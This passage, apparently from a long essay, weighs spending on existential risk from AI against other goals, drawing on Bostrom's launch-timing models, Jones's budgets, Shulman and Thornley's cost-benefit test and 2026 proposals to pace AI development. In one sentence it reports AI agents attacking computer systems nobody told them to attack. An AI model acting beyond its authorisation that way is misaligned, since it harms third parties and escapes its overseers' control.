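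Nobody knows whether moving money from malaria control to existential risk would do enough good to outweigh the loss of five million lives. Someone who thinks it would has a serious case for moving the money, but calling malaria control a goal that can wait leaves out those deaths.

### Other goals as a way to survive

Some work on health, poverty or justice might also reduce existential risk. Networks that detect new diseases could give early warning of an engineered pandemic, and cooperating on health could help governments agree on AI. Richer countries with secure supplies of food and energy may have less reason to fight. Stable governments can better regulate a dangerous technology, and the agreement Ord hopes for between the United States and China depends on governments that can negotiate it and keep to it.

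These links are plausible, but it would be a coincidence if the best way to prevent malaria were also the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe. Indirect help has to work through several steps, each of which reduces its effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that a $100 million development programme lowers the chance of a major war by 0.1 percentage points, and that such a war would raise existential risk by 5 percentage points. The programme then lowers existential risk by 0.005 percentage points, half as much as a safety project that costs the same and lowers it by 0.01 points.

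The Rethink Priorities researchers accept this and don't claim that indirect work is the most effective way to make AI safe. But the development programme also feeds and educates people, so a donor who cares about both goals may still prefer it. The gap between direct and indirect work is smaller when the other goal is closely related to the risk, as disease surveillance is to pandemics. There is little evidence about broader goals. People replying to Clatterbuck and colleagues asked, among other things, how much democracy matters for resilience against global catastrophes, and nobody seems able to answer that with much confidence.

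A near deadline also weakens the case for indirect help that takes a long time to set up. Building a trustworthy government or a national health service takes decades, which is too long if AI becomes dangerous in 2030. Keeping an existing one running helps almost immediately, because its staff and laboratories are already at work. A government that closed its disease surveillance network this year to pay for AI safety would leave its country more exposed to a pandemic next year, whatever happened with AI.

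## What it costs to delay advanced AI

People who fear advanced AI can try to delay it as well as prepare for it faster. But advanced AI might also cure diseases, make people richer and protect them from other catastrophes, so putting existential risk first could hold back several other goals. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom, 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). If safe superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths.

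### If all future lives count

Bostrom made the classic case for patience in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He showed that if future people count as much as present ones, lowering existential risk can justify even a very long delay in technology, because a catastrophe would destroy the whole future after it, which is far more than the years lost to a delay.

Suppose civilisation could last a billion years after superintelligence arrives, and each of those years is equally good. Starting ten million years late would lose 1 per cent of that future, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by just over one percentage point. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about one in 100 million.

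This argument assumes that the future will be long. In Thorstad's model with a permanent risk of 20 per cent a century, surviving this century is worth only about 500 years, so lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about five years. The argument also ignores the dangers people face while they wait, such as a nuclear war that safe superintelligence might have prevented.

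Binder included those dangers in a simple model in 2021. In it, humanity's chance of a good future is its chance of surviving until advanced AI is launched, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes safely. Waiting lowers the first chance and raises the second. His rule is to wait until the proportional yearly gain in the chance of a safe launch falls to the yearly risk from everything else.

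For example, suppose other dangers carry a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. If the AI risk starts at 10 per cent, a year's research cuts it to 9 per cent, so the chance of a safe launch rises from 90 to 91 per cent. That is a proportional gain of 1.1 per cent, against a 0.1 per cent risk from other dangers during the year, so waiting is clearly right. The gain falls to the level of that risk when the AI risk is about 1 per cent, more than twenty years later.

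How much AI risk to accept depends on who is deciding. A government that thinks it has a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would launch advanced AI after only about a year, when the AI risk was about 9 per cent. People who care mainly about their own survival should therefore accept a more dangerous launch than is best for humanity.

### If only existing people count

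In a 2026 paper, Bostrom works out how much danger people alive today should accept. He takes a person-affecting view, here counting only the interests of people who already exist. All of them will die fairly soon without some medical breakthrough, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when:

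(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. But if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on what Bostrom assumes about medicine.

The next model allows people to wait while the technology becomes safer. Each year of research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining AI risk, but ordinary causes kill about 2.5 per cent of the people alive today. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

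(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate after it, and *r* is the rate at which research shrinks the risk. This is close to Binder's rule, with individual deaths in place of human extinction. The table gives the wait implied by Bostrom's formula.

| AI risk if launched today | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
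|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch, as the middle row shows. If the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, waiting a year lowers it by only half a percentage point while 2.5 per cent of people die, so waiting isn't worthwhile. If the risk falls by 90 per cent a year, it drops from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent in 1.7 years, and waiting longer would reduce it little further. At 10 per cent a year, waiting remains worthwhile for nearly a decade. That wait raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, although about a fifth of the people alive today would die before the launch.

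Bostrom then adds a discount rate, which makes later years of life count for less, and supposes that life after superintelligence would also be better. These are the results for a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year:

| Assumption | Risk at the best launch date | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 15% | 11.3 years |
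| Discounted, and life afterwards is twice as good | 25% | 6.7 years |
| Discounted, and life afterwards is immeasurably better | 34% | 3.6 years |

Discounting favours a longer wait because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. It has an even larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching, where a 3 per cent discount rate lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 to 44 per cent. A better life after the launch favours launching earlier, but only up to a point, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy that life and waiting still improves their chances.

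People may also dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Accounting for this caution, using a typical estimate from health economics, makes the optimal delay somewhat longer.

Young and old people have conflicting interests that the averages don't show. With the same 50 per cent risk and no discounting, someone with ten years left to live would do best to wait about four months, and someone with sixty years left nearly thirteen years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain.

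### Fast development and a late pause

Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach advanced AI capability quickly, then be ready to pause before they deploy it fully.

His reason is that safety research should progress fastest once the system exists, because researchers no longer have to guess what it will be like. They can test it, watch how it fails and use its abilities to help with their work. He supposes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, it is also best to speed up development before the pause.

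He prefers a policy that responds to evidence rather than one that fixes the launch date in advance. In one version, nobody knows at first whether the system's risk is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or something in between. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. Developers launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

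This plan works only if someone can stop at the right moment. Bostrom acknowledges that it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is a matter of months, so a leader that paused for two years would lose its place. The plan also works best if the danger begins mainly at full deployment, but a system that helps build its successors could become dangerous while its developers were still studying it.

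Bostrom lists many ways a pause in AI development could go wrong. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Research could move to secret military projects, or computing power could build up and make progress more sudden when work resumed. He doesn't think his models are enough to recommend any particular policy.

### What the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Whoever launches superintelligence accepts a risk on everyone's behalf, unlike a patient who agrees to their own surgery. Häggström admits that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first.

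He also doubts that people value long life as much as the model assumes. He thinks most would reject even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. People who debated the paper with Bostrom online pointed out that many also want their children to live happily and humanity to continue. Bostrom discusses concern for others, but only for people alive now. He argues that the wish to protect grandchildren favours delay while the wish to save grandparents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel. Concern for people not yet born favours delay and is not offset in this way.

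Even a little concern for later generations makes a large difference. In the example where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, suppose existing people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. They would then wait about 20 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 19.

Others disputed the assumed gain in lifespan, arguing that powerful people might keep the new medicine for themselves or use the technology to make everyone else's lives worse than death. Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. By his arithmetic, killing 97 per cent of humanity so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years would be a slight improvement, because it would raise the average from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would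 call that a success.

Medicine might also advance without superintelligence. Bostrom finds that much lower death rates would make longer waits worthwhile, but critics complained that he never estimates how likely such progress is. He agreed that advances in longevity or in preserving people's brains after death would favour a later launch, but said that longevity research has been slow so far and few people want brain preservation.

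In reply to his critics, Bostrom said he would not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately, just as he worked out in earlier papers what follows if all future lives count. Häggström had anticipated this defence and calls it a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer retreats to a modest claim when challenged but lets readers take away a bolder one. The paper states its restriction clearly, but the abstract opens with the surgery comparison before the restriction appears, and the comparison is much easier to remember.

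### Growth without longer lives

If AI made people richer but didn't lengthen their lives, the acceptable risk could be far smaller. The economist Charles Jones studied this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises the model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer.

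Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI makes people 10 per cent richer each year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and that people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. At first, running the AI for another year is worthwhile, because it raises consumption by 10 per cent and the added risk is equivalent to a loss of 6 per cent. But as people get richer, they value life more relative to extra consumption. If each 10 per cent rise in consumption always adds the same amount to well-being, they should switch the AI off after 40 years and keep their wealth, having run a 33 per cent total risk of extinction. If the marginal value of consumption falls faster, in inverse proportion to the square of consumption, they should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent.

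Jones also found that people should tolerate a much greater total risk if AI lowers death rates. This fits Bostrom's result, in which nearly all the benefit comes from longer lives. So someone who thinks AI will mostly bring cheaper goods and services has much less reason to hurry than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

### Calls for delay in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing that research, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

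In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for pacing frontier AI. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian states.

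Amodei also thought the time was right to slow down. He wrote that researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak models of 2023, but can learn a lot from current ones. He argued that "even an extra year or two" could now greatly reduce the danger. This resembles Bostrom's case for a late pause, though Amodei wants to slow down before the most powerful systems exist.

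In the models above, a year's delay has to lower a 10 per cent AI risk by about 2.2 percentage points for existing people to live longer on average, using Bostrom's figures. If the goal is humanity's survival and other dangers carry a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a reduction of 0.1 points is enough. A two-year delay that halved the 10 per cent risk would therefore be worth it on either view. It would be much harder to justify to existing people if most of the extra time were wasted.

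In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would include risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and the world would lose great benefits. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

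A fixed wait has little effect when each generation of AI takes a year to build. If AI cut that to one month, a 90-day wait would stretch each cycle to about four months, and a 14-day wait would stretch it to about six weeks. The wait therefore slows progress most when AI is improving itself fastest, which is the situation Amodei fears.

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, calling for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said its pause in September had come at a "real competitive cost". Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal relies on agreement between companies and doesn't say who would check that they complied.

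### Too much delay or too little

Some critics thought these plans gave too much power to governments and large companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam asked who would control the officials who could shut down AI systems. He also feared that leading companies would write rules their smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow.

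Other critics want a much longer delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

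In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that AI companies can use to make AI more capable, with independent auditors checking how the companies use it. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by a year. They expect that this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

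Whether the United States can slow down alone depends partly on how much Chinese developers learn from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from them, so the gap might barely change. This weakens the claim that any slowdown would give China the lead, but a six-month delay is much shorter than the many years Lifland thinks necessary.

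Outsiders can't easily tell how much time anyone has gained so far. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company released two new models on 9 November. However, Anthropic had mentioned the delay to investors in October, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, so Anthropic would lose less than six weeks of progress.

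Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that by early December, Anthropic was working with outside evaluators and OpenAI had agreed to admit some. But OpenAI had also released another frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google had released four since mid-October. If one company waits six weeks while its rivals keep going, advanced AI may arrive on almost the same date. The delay would then do very little harm to patients, but it would also add hardly any time to make AI safe.

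## How large a share existential risk should get

A government that can't slow AI down can still pay for research and institutions that make it safer. It then has to decide how much money to take from schools, hospitals and foreign aid. That depends on the rule it uses to compare these goals, and a nearer deadline matters a great deal under some rules and hardly at all under others.

### Survival above everything else

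The simplest rule is Bostrom's maxipok principle, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom wrote that people who want the greatest total well-being, and who treat a gamble as worth its average payoff, should make existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He offers maxipok as a rule of thumb for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole, so it doesn't rule out acting for personal reasons, such as friendship.

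A foundation that followed maxipok with all its money would close every programme that didn't aim to reduce existential risk, whether advanced AI was due in 2030 or 2300. The date would affect only which safety projects work best. Someone who reaches this conclusion through maxipok therefore doesn't need a near-term deadline to justify it.

MacAskill and Assadi challenge maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They accept that effects on the far future matter most, but deny that survival is the only way to improve it. In one of their examples, small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone, creating a 1 per cent chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5 per cent worse at every later time. Maxipok implies choosing the world government. But if survival without it has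 a value of 1 and extinction has a value of 0, the status quo has an expected value of 0.99 and the world government only 0.95. The world government would be the better choice only if the risk of extinction without it exceeded 5 per cent.

More ordinary choices also involve both kinds of gain. Forethought, for example, compares work to prevent an AI takeover with work to improve the future that follows. If humanity will probably survive but achieve only a small part of what it could, there is more to gain from improving the future than from securing it, but it is much harder to know how. Nobody can test whether a constitution written in 2030 will still do good in a million years, while safety researchers can at least test today's AI systems.

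Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly all likely futures were either extremely good or almost worthless. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy, and they consider three reasons to believe it:

- Any reasonably good civilisation might eventually work out what is best and do it. But an immortal dictator could learn what is best and not care, or could avoid hearing any argument that might change his mind.
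- Value might have an upper limit that any large, happy society gets close to. But suffering seems to have no matching limit, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad, so bad futures would still differ enormously.
- The best use of resources might be so much better than ordinary uses that everything else counts for almost nothing. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. But even if it is true, different groups could divide up space and only some of them might use their part well, so the future could achieve any fraction of its possible value.

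Bostrom himself allows that existential risk is a less useful concept if likely futures vary continuously from good to bad.

Another defence of maxipok is that the effects of everything except a catastrophe fade with time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it can copy itself and check the copies against stored originals. They think civilisation is at least as likely to settle permanently into an arrangement like this within the century as to go extinct. If they are right and advanced AI is near, so are decisions about who holds power, what rights digital minds have and who owns the resources of space.

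Their argument weakens the claim that existential risk should get the whole budget, but it doesn't justify giving any of that money to a malaria charity. All of it would still go to improving the far future, and they disagree with Bostrom only about how to divide it between survival and other improvements.

### Spending until the returns are equal

Economists would normally divide a budget by moving money to wherever the next dollar would do the most good, until it would do the same amount of good for every goal.

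The effective altruism movement often estimates the good that extra money would do by scoring problems on scale, tractability and neglectedness. In the most precise version, scale is the good done by solving 1 per cent of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that 1 per cent more effort would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra sum of money would increase the effort. Multiplying the three gives the good that the extra sum would do.

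Suppose the world spends $100 million a year on a problem, 1 per cent more spending would solve 0.2 per cent of it, and solving 1 per cent of it does 1,000 units of good. Another $1 million would then do 200 units of good. If the world already spent $1 billion a year and nothing else had changed, another $1 million would do only 20. A high score is therefore a much stronger reason to fund the next project than to fund the hundredth.

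To see what this implies for a whole budget, imagine that humanity has 100 units of resources. It gives *x* units to existential risk and the rest to other goals, and the total good is:

3√*x* + √(100 − *x*)

The 3 is the weight on existential risk, and the square roots mean that each extra unit does less good than the one before. The best division gives existential risk 90 units, because at that point one more unit would do the same good whether it went to existential risk or to the other goals. If a nearer date doubles the weight to 6, existential risk should get about 97 units.

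These shares depend heavily on how quickly returns fall. The table gives the best share for existential risk when both sides have the same kind of returns.

| How returns behave | Risk's share at weight 3 | Risk's share at weight 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 100 |
| Square root (four times the spending does twice the good) | 90 | 97 |
| Logarithm (each doubling of spending adds the same good) | 75 | 86 |
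| Steeper (each doubling adds half as much as the last) | 63 | 71 |

With constant returns, existential risk should get everything if its weight is above 1, and a nearer date then makes no difference. With diminishing returns, it should get everything only if the last unit spent on it still does more good than the first unit spent elsewhere. That is very hard to believe for humanity as a whole, since the first units spent elsewhere buy food and basic vaccines. It is easier to believe for one donor with $1,000, because the gift is too small to change the returns to anything. The donor can reasonably give it all to existential risk without thinking that everyone should.

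Raising the share for existential risk from 90 to 97 units takes nearly three-quarters of the money that other goals had left. At the doubled weight, this is the best division, but it increases the total good only from 60.1 to 60.8, or about 1 per cent. So when existential risk already has most of the budget, a nearer date does little to justify giving it the rest.

A nearer date might not double the weight. It can make the problem more neglected but also less tractable, and it limits how much money anyone can spend well. If the field only has enough good staff and projects to use 60 units before the date, the risk should get 60 units, whatever its weight. Forethought had this worry about funders preparing for AI in 2027.

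Returns on spending to reduce existential risk may fall steeply. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that a sensible government funds the best projects first, and that projects often reduce one another's value. In their example, there is a 10 per cent chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the combined risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and a network to detect new pathogens would halve the second. Either measure alone cuts the combined risk by half a percentage point, but once one is in place, the other cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

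Shulman and Thornley put American spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019, and worldwide spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. The AI figure relies on an estimate for 2020, and the field has grown a great deal since. If it could still usefully spend much more than it does, equalising marginal returns across goals would justify a much larger share for existential risk, perhaps including most new money. It would justify closing every other programme only if the returns on reducing existential risk hardly fell as spending rose.

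### What people would pay for their own safety

A government doesn't have to care about the far future to spend money on preventing catastrophes. It can ask what its own citizens would pay to reduce their chance of dying in one, as it already does when it regulates cars and air pollution. Shulman and Thornley apply this method to the United States:

1. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they put the total risk at 17 per cent or more over a century, or about 1.85 per cent a decade if it stays constant.
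2. They describe a ten-year programme to reduce these dangers, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion.
3. They assume that it would lower the risk this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's chance of dying would then fall by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. They value each life at $7 million, the low end of the range that the Department of Transportation uses. The benefit comes to $1.27 trillion.
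5. They suppose that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it at 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion.

So the programme is worth more than it costs even if future generations count for nothing, because about 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. With less cautious assumptions, including a 0.5-point reduction in risk, the benefits exceed the costs by more than 20 to 1.

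The third step is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This figure is a judgement without any data behind it. With their other cautious assumptions, the programme fails the test if it lowers the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. Biosecurity accounts for most of the cost, while AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion over the ten years, so a favourable result for the whole programme is only weak evidence about how much to spend on AI.

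This calculation is more sensitive to the date than any other in the section. If the same catastrophe were due in 2100 instead of 2035, the discounted benefit would fall from $646 billion to about $8 billion, and most Americans alive today would have died of other causes by then. Shulman and Thornley spread the AI risk evenly over a century, which puts the risk in the next decade at about 1 per cent. If Ord's whole 10 per cent fell in that decade, a project that removed a twentieth of the decade's AI risk would lower it by 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.05. By their cautious method, the project's value would rise from about $320 billion to $3.2 trillion.

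Shulman and Thornley think that governments should use this ordinary test rather than follow longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key part, or the largest part, of what makes actions good or bad. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad might cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would soon remove it. They also expect that governments using the test would prevent nearly as much existential risk as longtermist ones, because they would already fund the best projects and the remaining ones add little.

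That expectation depends on what safety requires. If a few billion dollars of research would make AI safe, the two policies would have similar results. But if Lifland is right that safety takes many years of delay, the most important measure would require a far greater sacrifice than anything on Shulman and Thornley's list, and it might fail a test that counted only people alive today.

Voters may also care about more than their own safety. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. If each American would pay $5 a year to protect future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion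 a year on projects like refuges, which would save few people now but could let survivors rebuild.

### Jones's budget for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI alone. He starts with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of its output when facing a death risk of about 0.3 per cent. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

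His rule for dividing income between safety and consumption is:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is measured in multiples of a year's consumption, and $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a 1 per cent risk and an effectiveness of only 0.01, the rule gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8 per cent of its output.

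In his full model, AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best budget is then 15.8 per cent of each year's output, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Only the date changes between rows of the table, and the third column is the yearly share multiplied by the number of years.

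| Catastrophe due in | Best yearly spending, as a share of output | Total spending, in years of output | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 16.9% | 0.8 | 0.78% |
| 10 years | 15.8% | 1.6 | 0.67% |
| 20 years | 10.2% | 2.0 | 0.62% |

A nearer date raises the best yearly budget but lowers the total, because taking the same sum out of fewer years would hurt people more. Someone who moves their forecast from twenty years to five should therefore want faster spending, a smaller total and a less complete solution. (Jones keeps the total risk at 1 per cent for every date. If a nearer date also made the catastrophe more likely, the budget would rise further.)

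Since most of his inputs are guesses, Jones repeats the calculation with 10 million random combinations. The best budget averages 8.1 per cent of output and is at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of cases. In a third, it is zero, either because the risk is very low or because money does too little to reduce it. Even with a 1 per cent risk, the best budget would be zero if money were only a fifth as effective as he first assumes. The average is not quite a recommendation, because a government has to choose one budget without knowing which combination is true. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the research for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

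Shulman and Thornley favour more spending to reduce the risk, and Jones favours far more than they do. American output is about $29 trillion a year, so Jones's 15.8 per cent is about $4.6 trillion. Shulman and Thornley's allowance for AI safety and governance averages at most $1 billion a year. They add up measures that a government could fund now, while Jones assumes that spending continues to reduce the risk smoothly even when it reaches trillions of dollars. Nobody has listed safety projects that could use that much money. Delaying AI is the most plausible way to spend on that scale, because a delay would mean lost output, which Jones counts as spending in the Covid example.

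Valuing existing lives can also be a reason to accept risk. In slides on his earlier model of AI and growth, Jones (2025) considers AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. The highest acceptable risk is 33 per cent, or 2 per cent or less if extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer. If AI also halved death rates, the limit would be about 25 per cent even with that faster loss of value. So this method can support a large safety budget and, like Bostrom's 2026 paper, a fairly risky launch.

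On either scale, existential risk gets a larger share but never everything, because people also value what they consume now. If Jones's least favourable cases hold, a near date for AI might justify putting existential risk first only when the case for it and the case for other goals are otherwise equally strong.

### The price of a tonne of carbon

Governments use a version of this method for climate change. The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, and cutting a tonne of emissions is worthwhile if it costs less than that. In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) calculated how much tipping points add to the social cost of carbon. They reviewed 52 economic studies and combined the physically realistic treatments of eight tipping points in one model. They then ran the model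 10,000 times, with and without an extra pulse of emissions in 2020.

The expected cost was about $52 a tonne without tipping points and $65 with them, an increase of 24.5 per cent. A factory that could cut its emissions for $60 a tonne should therefore do so only if the government takes tipping points into account. When Dietz and colleagues varied all their assumptions together, the average increase was 42.8 per cent, and the cost at least doubled in about a tenth of the runs.

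Most of the main increase comes from methane escaping from the ocean floor (13.1 per cent) and carbon from thawing permafrost (8.4 per cent). A slower AMOC lowers the cost by 1.4 per cent because it reduces damaging warming in parts of Europe. This result covers a slowdown rather than a collapse, and the model leaves out changes in wind, rainfall and marine life.

In *Reply to Keen et al* (2022), the economists Dietz, Rising and colleagues answer critics who found their methods and conclusions senseless. They say Keen and colleagues seem to assume that the real damage will be larger. They agree that their own figures are "probable underestimates", since their model lacks some tipping points, some links between them and some kinds of harm, but they defend the model as a foundation others can build on.

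The figures are probably too low for the worst cases. In the model, all eight tipping points together reduce world consumption by only about 1.4 per cent at 6°C of warming. That loss is too small to include the wars and political breakdown that Kemp and colleagues want researchers to study, so the model can't measure existential risk. It does show how tipping points can justify more climate spending without a deadline. Damage that comes sooner counts for more, but no single year matters much, so the model supports a larger budget for emission cuts rather than priority over other goals.

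### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Maximising expected value can lead to the fanaticism that Bernard warned about. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 people for certain or pay for a project with a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction. If a billion billion people would otherwise live in the future, the project saves a million lives in expectation. That is 1,000 times as many as the certain option, so a donor who maximises expected value would choose the project. If the chance were 1,000 times smaller, someone could keep the expected value the same by claiming that the future will contain 1,000 times as many people.

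Every way to stop tiny chances of enormous value from dominating decisions has drawbacks. Putting an upper limit on value works, but MacAskill and Assadi point out that today's decisions would then depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens had fared. Ignoring very small probabilities can lead people to neglect projects that would work. If ten million donors each have a one in ten million chance of making the difference, and each ignores such a small chance, nobody pays for a project that would certainly succeed if they all gave.

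This objection applies much less to a near danger. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within a decade isn't tiny, and neither is a one in 1,000 chance that a national programme prevents it. People insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. The very small probabilities come from the claim that a vast future will follow, as in the case for lasting safety through AI that Bernard examined for Rethink Priorities.

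Fanaticism is therefore mainly an objection to spending all resources on existential risk. It also applies to the method of equal returns if the weight on existential risk comes from the size of the future. It hardly affects Shulman and Thornley's argument, which passes its test counting only people alive now.

### What people are owed now

All these methods treat money as available for whatever does the most good, but some of it may already be owed to someone. A man who owes his neighbour $1,000 can't refuse to pay because a charity would make better use of the money. On many accounts of justice, rich countries owe a similar debt to people harmed by their emissions or kept poor by unfair trade and past conquest. Dietz and colleagues find that an extra tonne of carbon dioxide tends to do the most damage in hotter, poorer regions such as South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, while some cold countries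 gain from warming.

Cost-benefit analysis can add to the unfairness because it values safety by what people will pay for it, and poor people can't pay much. A country whose citizens earn a hundredth of what Americans earn would put a far lower value on removing the same risk of death than the United States would.

One answer is to meet the duties first and divide only what remains. In the earlier example, the risk gets 90 of the 100 units. If justice requires giving 20 to people who are badly off now, the risk gets 80, and the total good falls by about 1 per cent from 31.6. At the doubled weight, the loss is about 4 per cent. When returns diminish, meeting a duty of this size reduces the total good only slightly.

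A near-term deadline can excuse a short delay in paying a debt. If a catastrophe threatened in 2028, a government might reasonably postpone compensation for climate damage by two years. But if the forecast then moved to 2030 and later to 2033, the people waiting would have good reason to think the money would never come. Many of those worst off now will also die before any postponed payment arrives.

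Justice also supports some spending on existential risk. Poor people have as strong a claim as anyone not to die because of a technology that others chose to build.

### Dividing money between moral views

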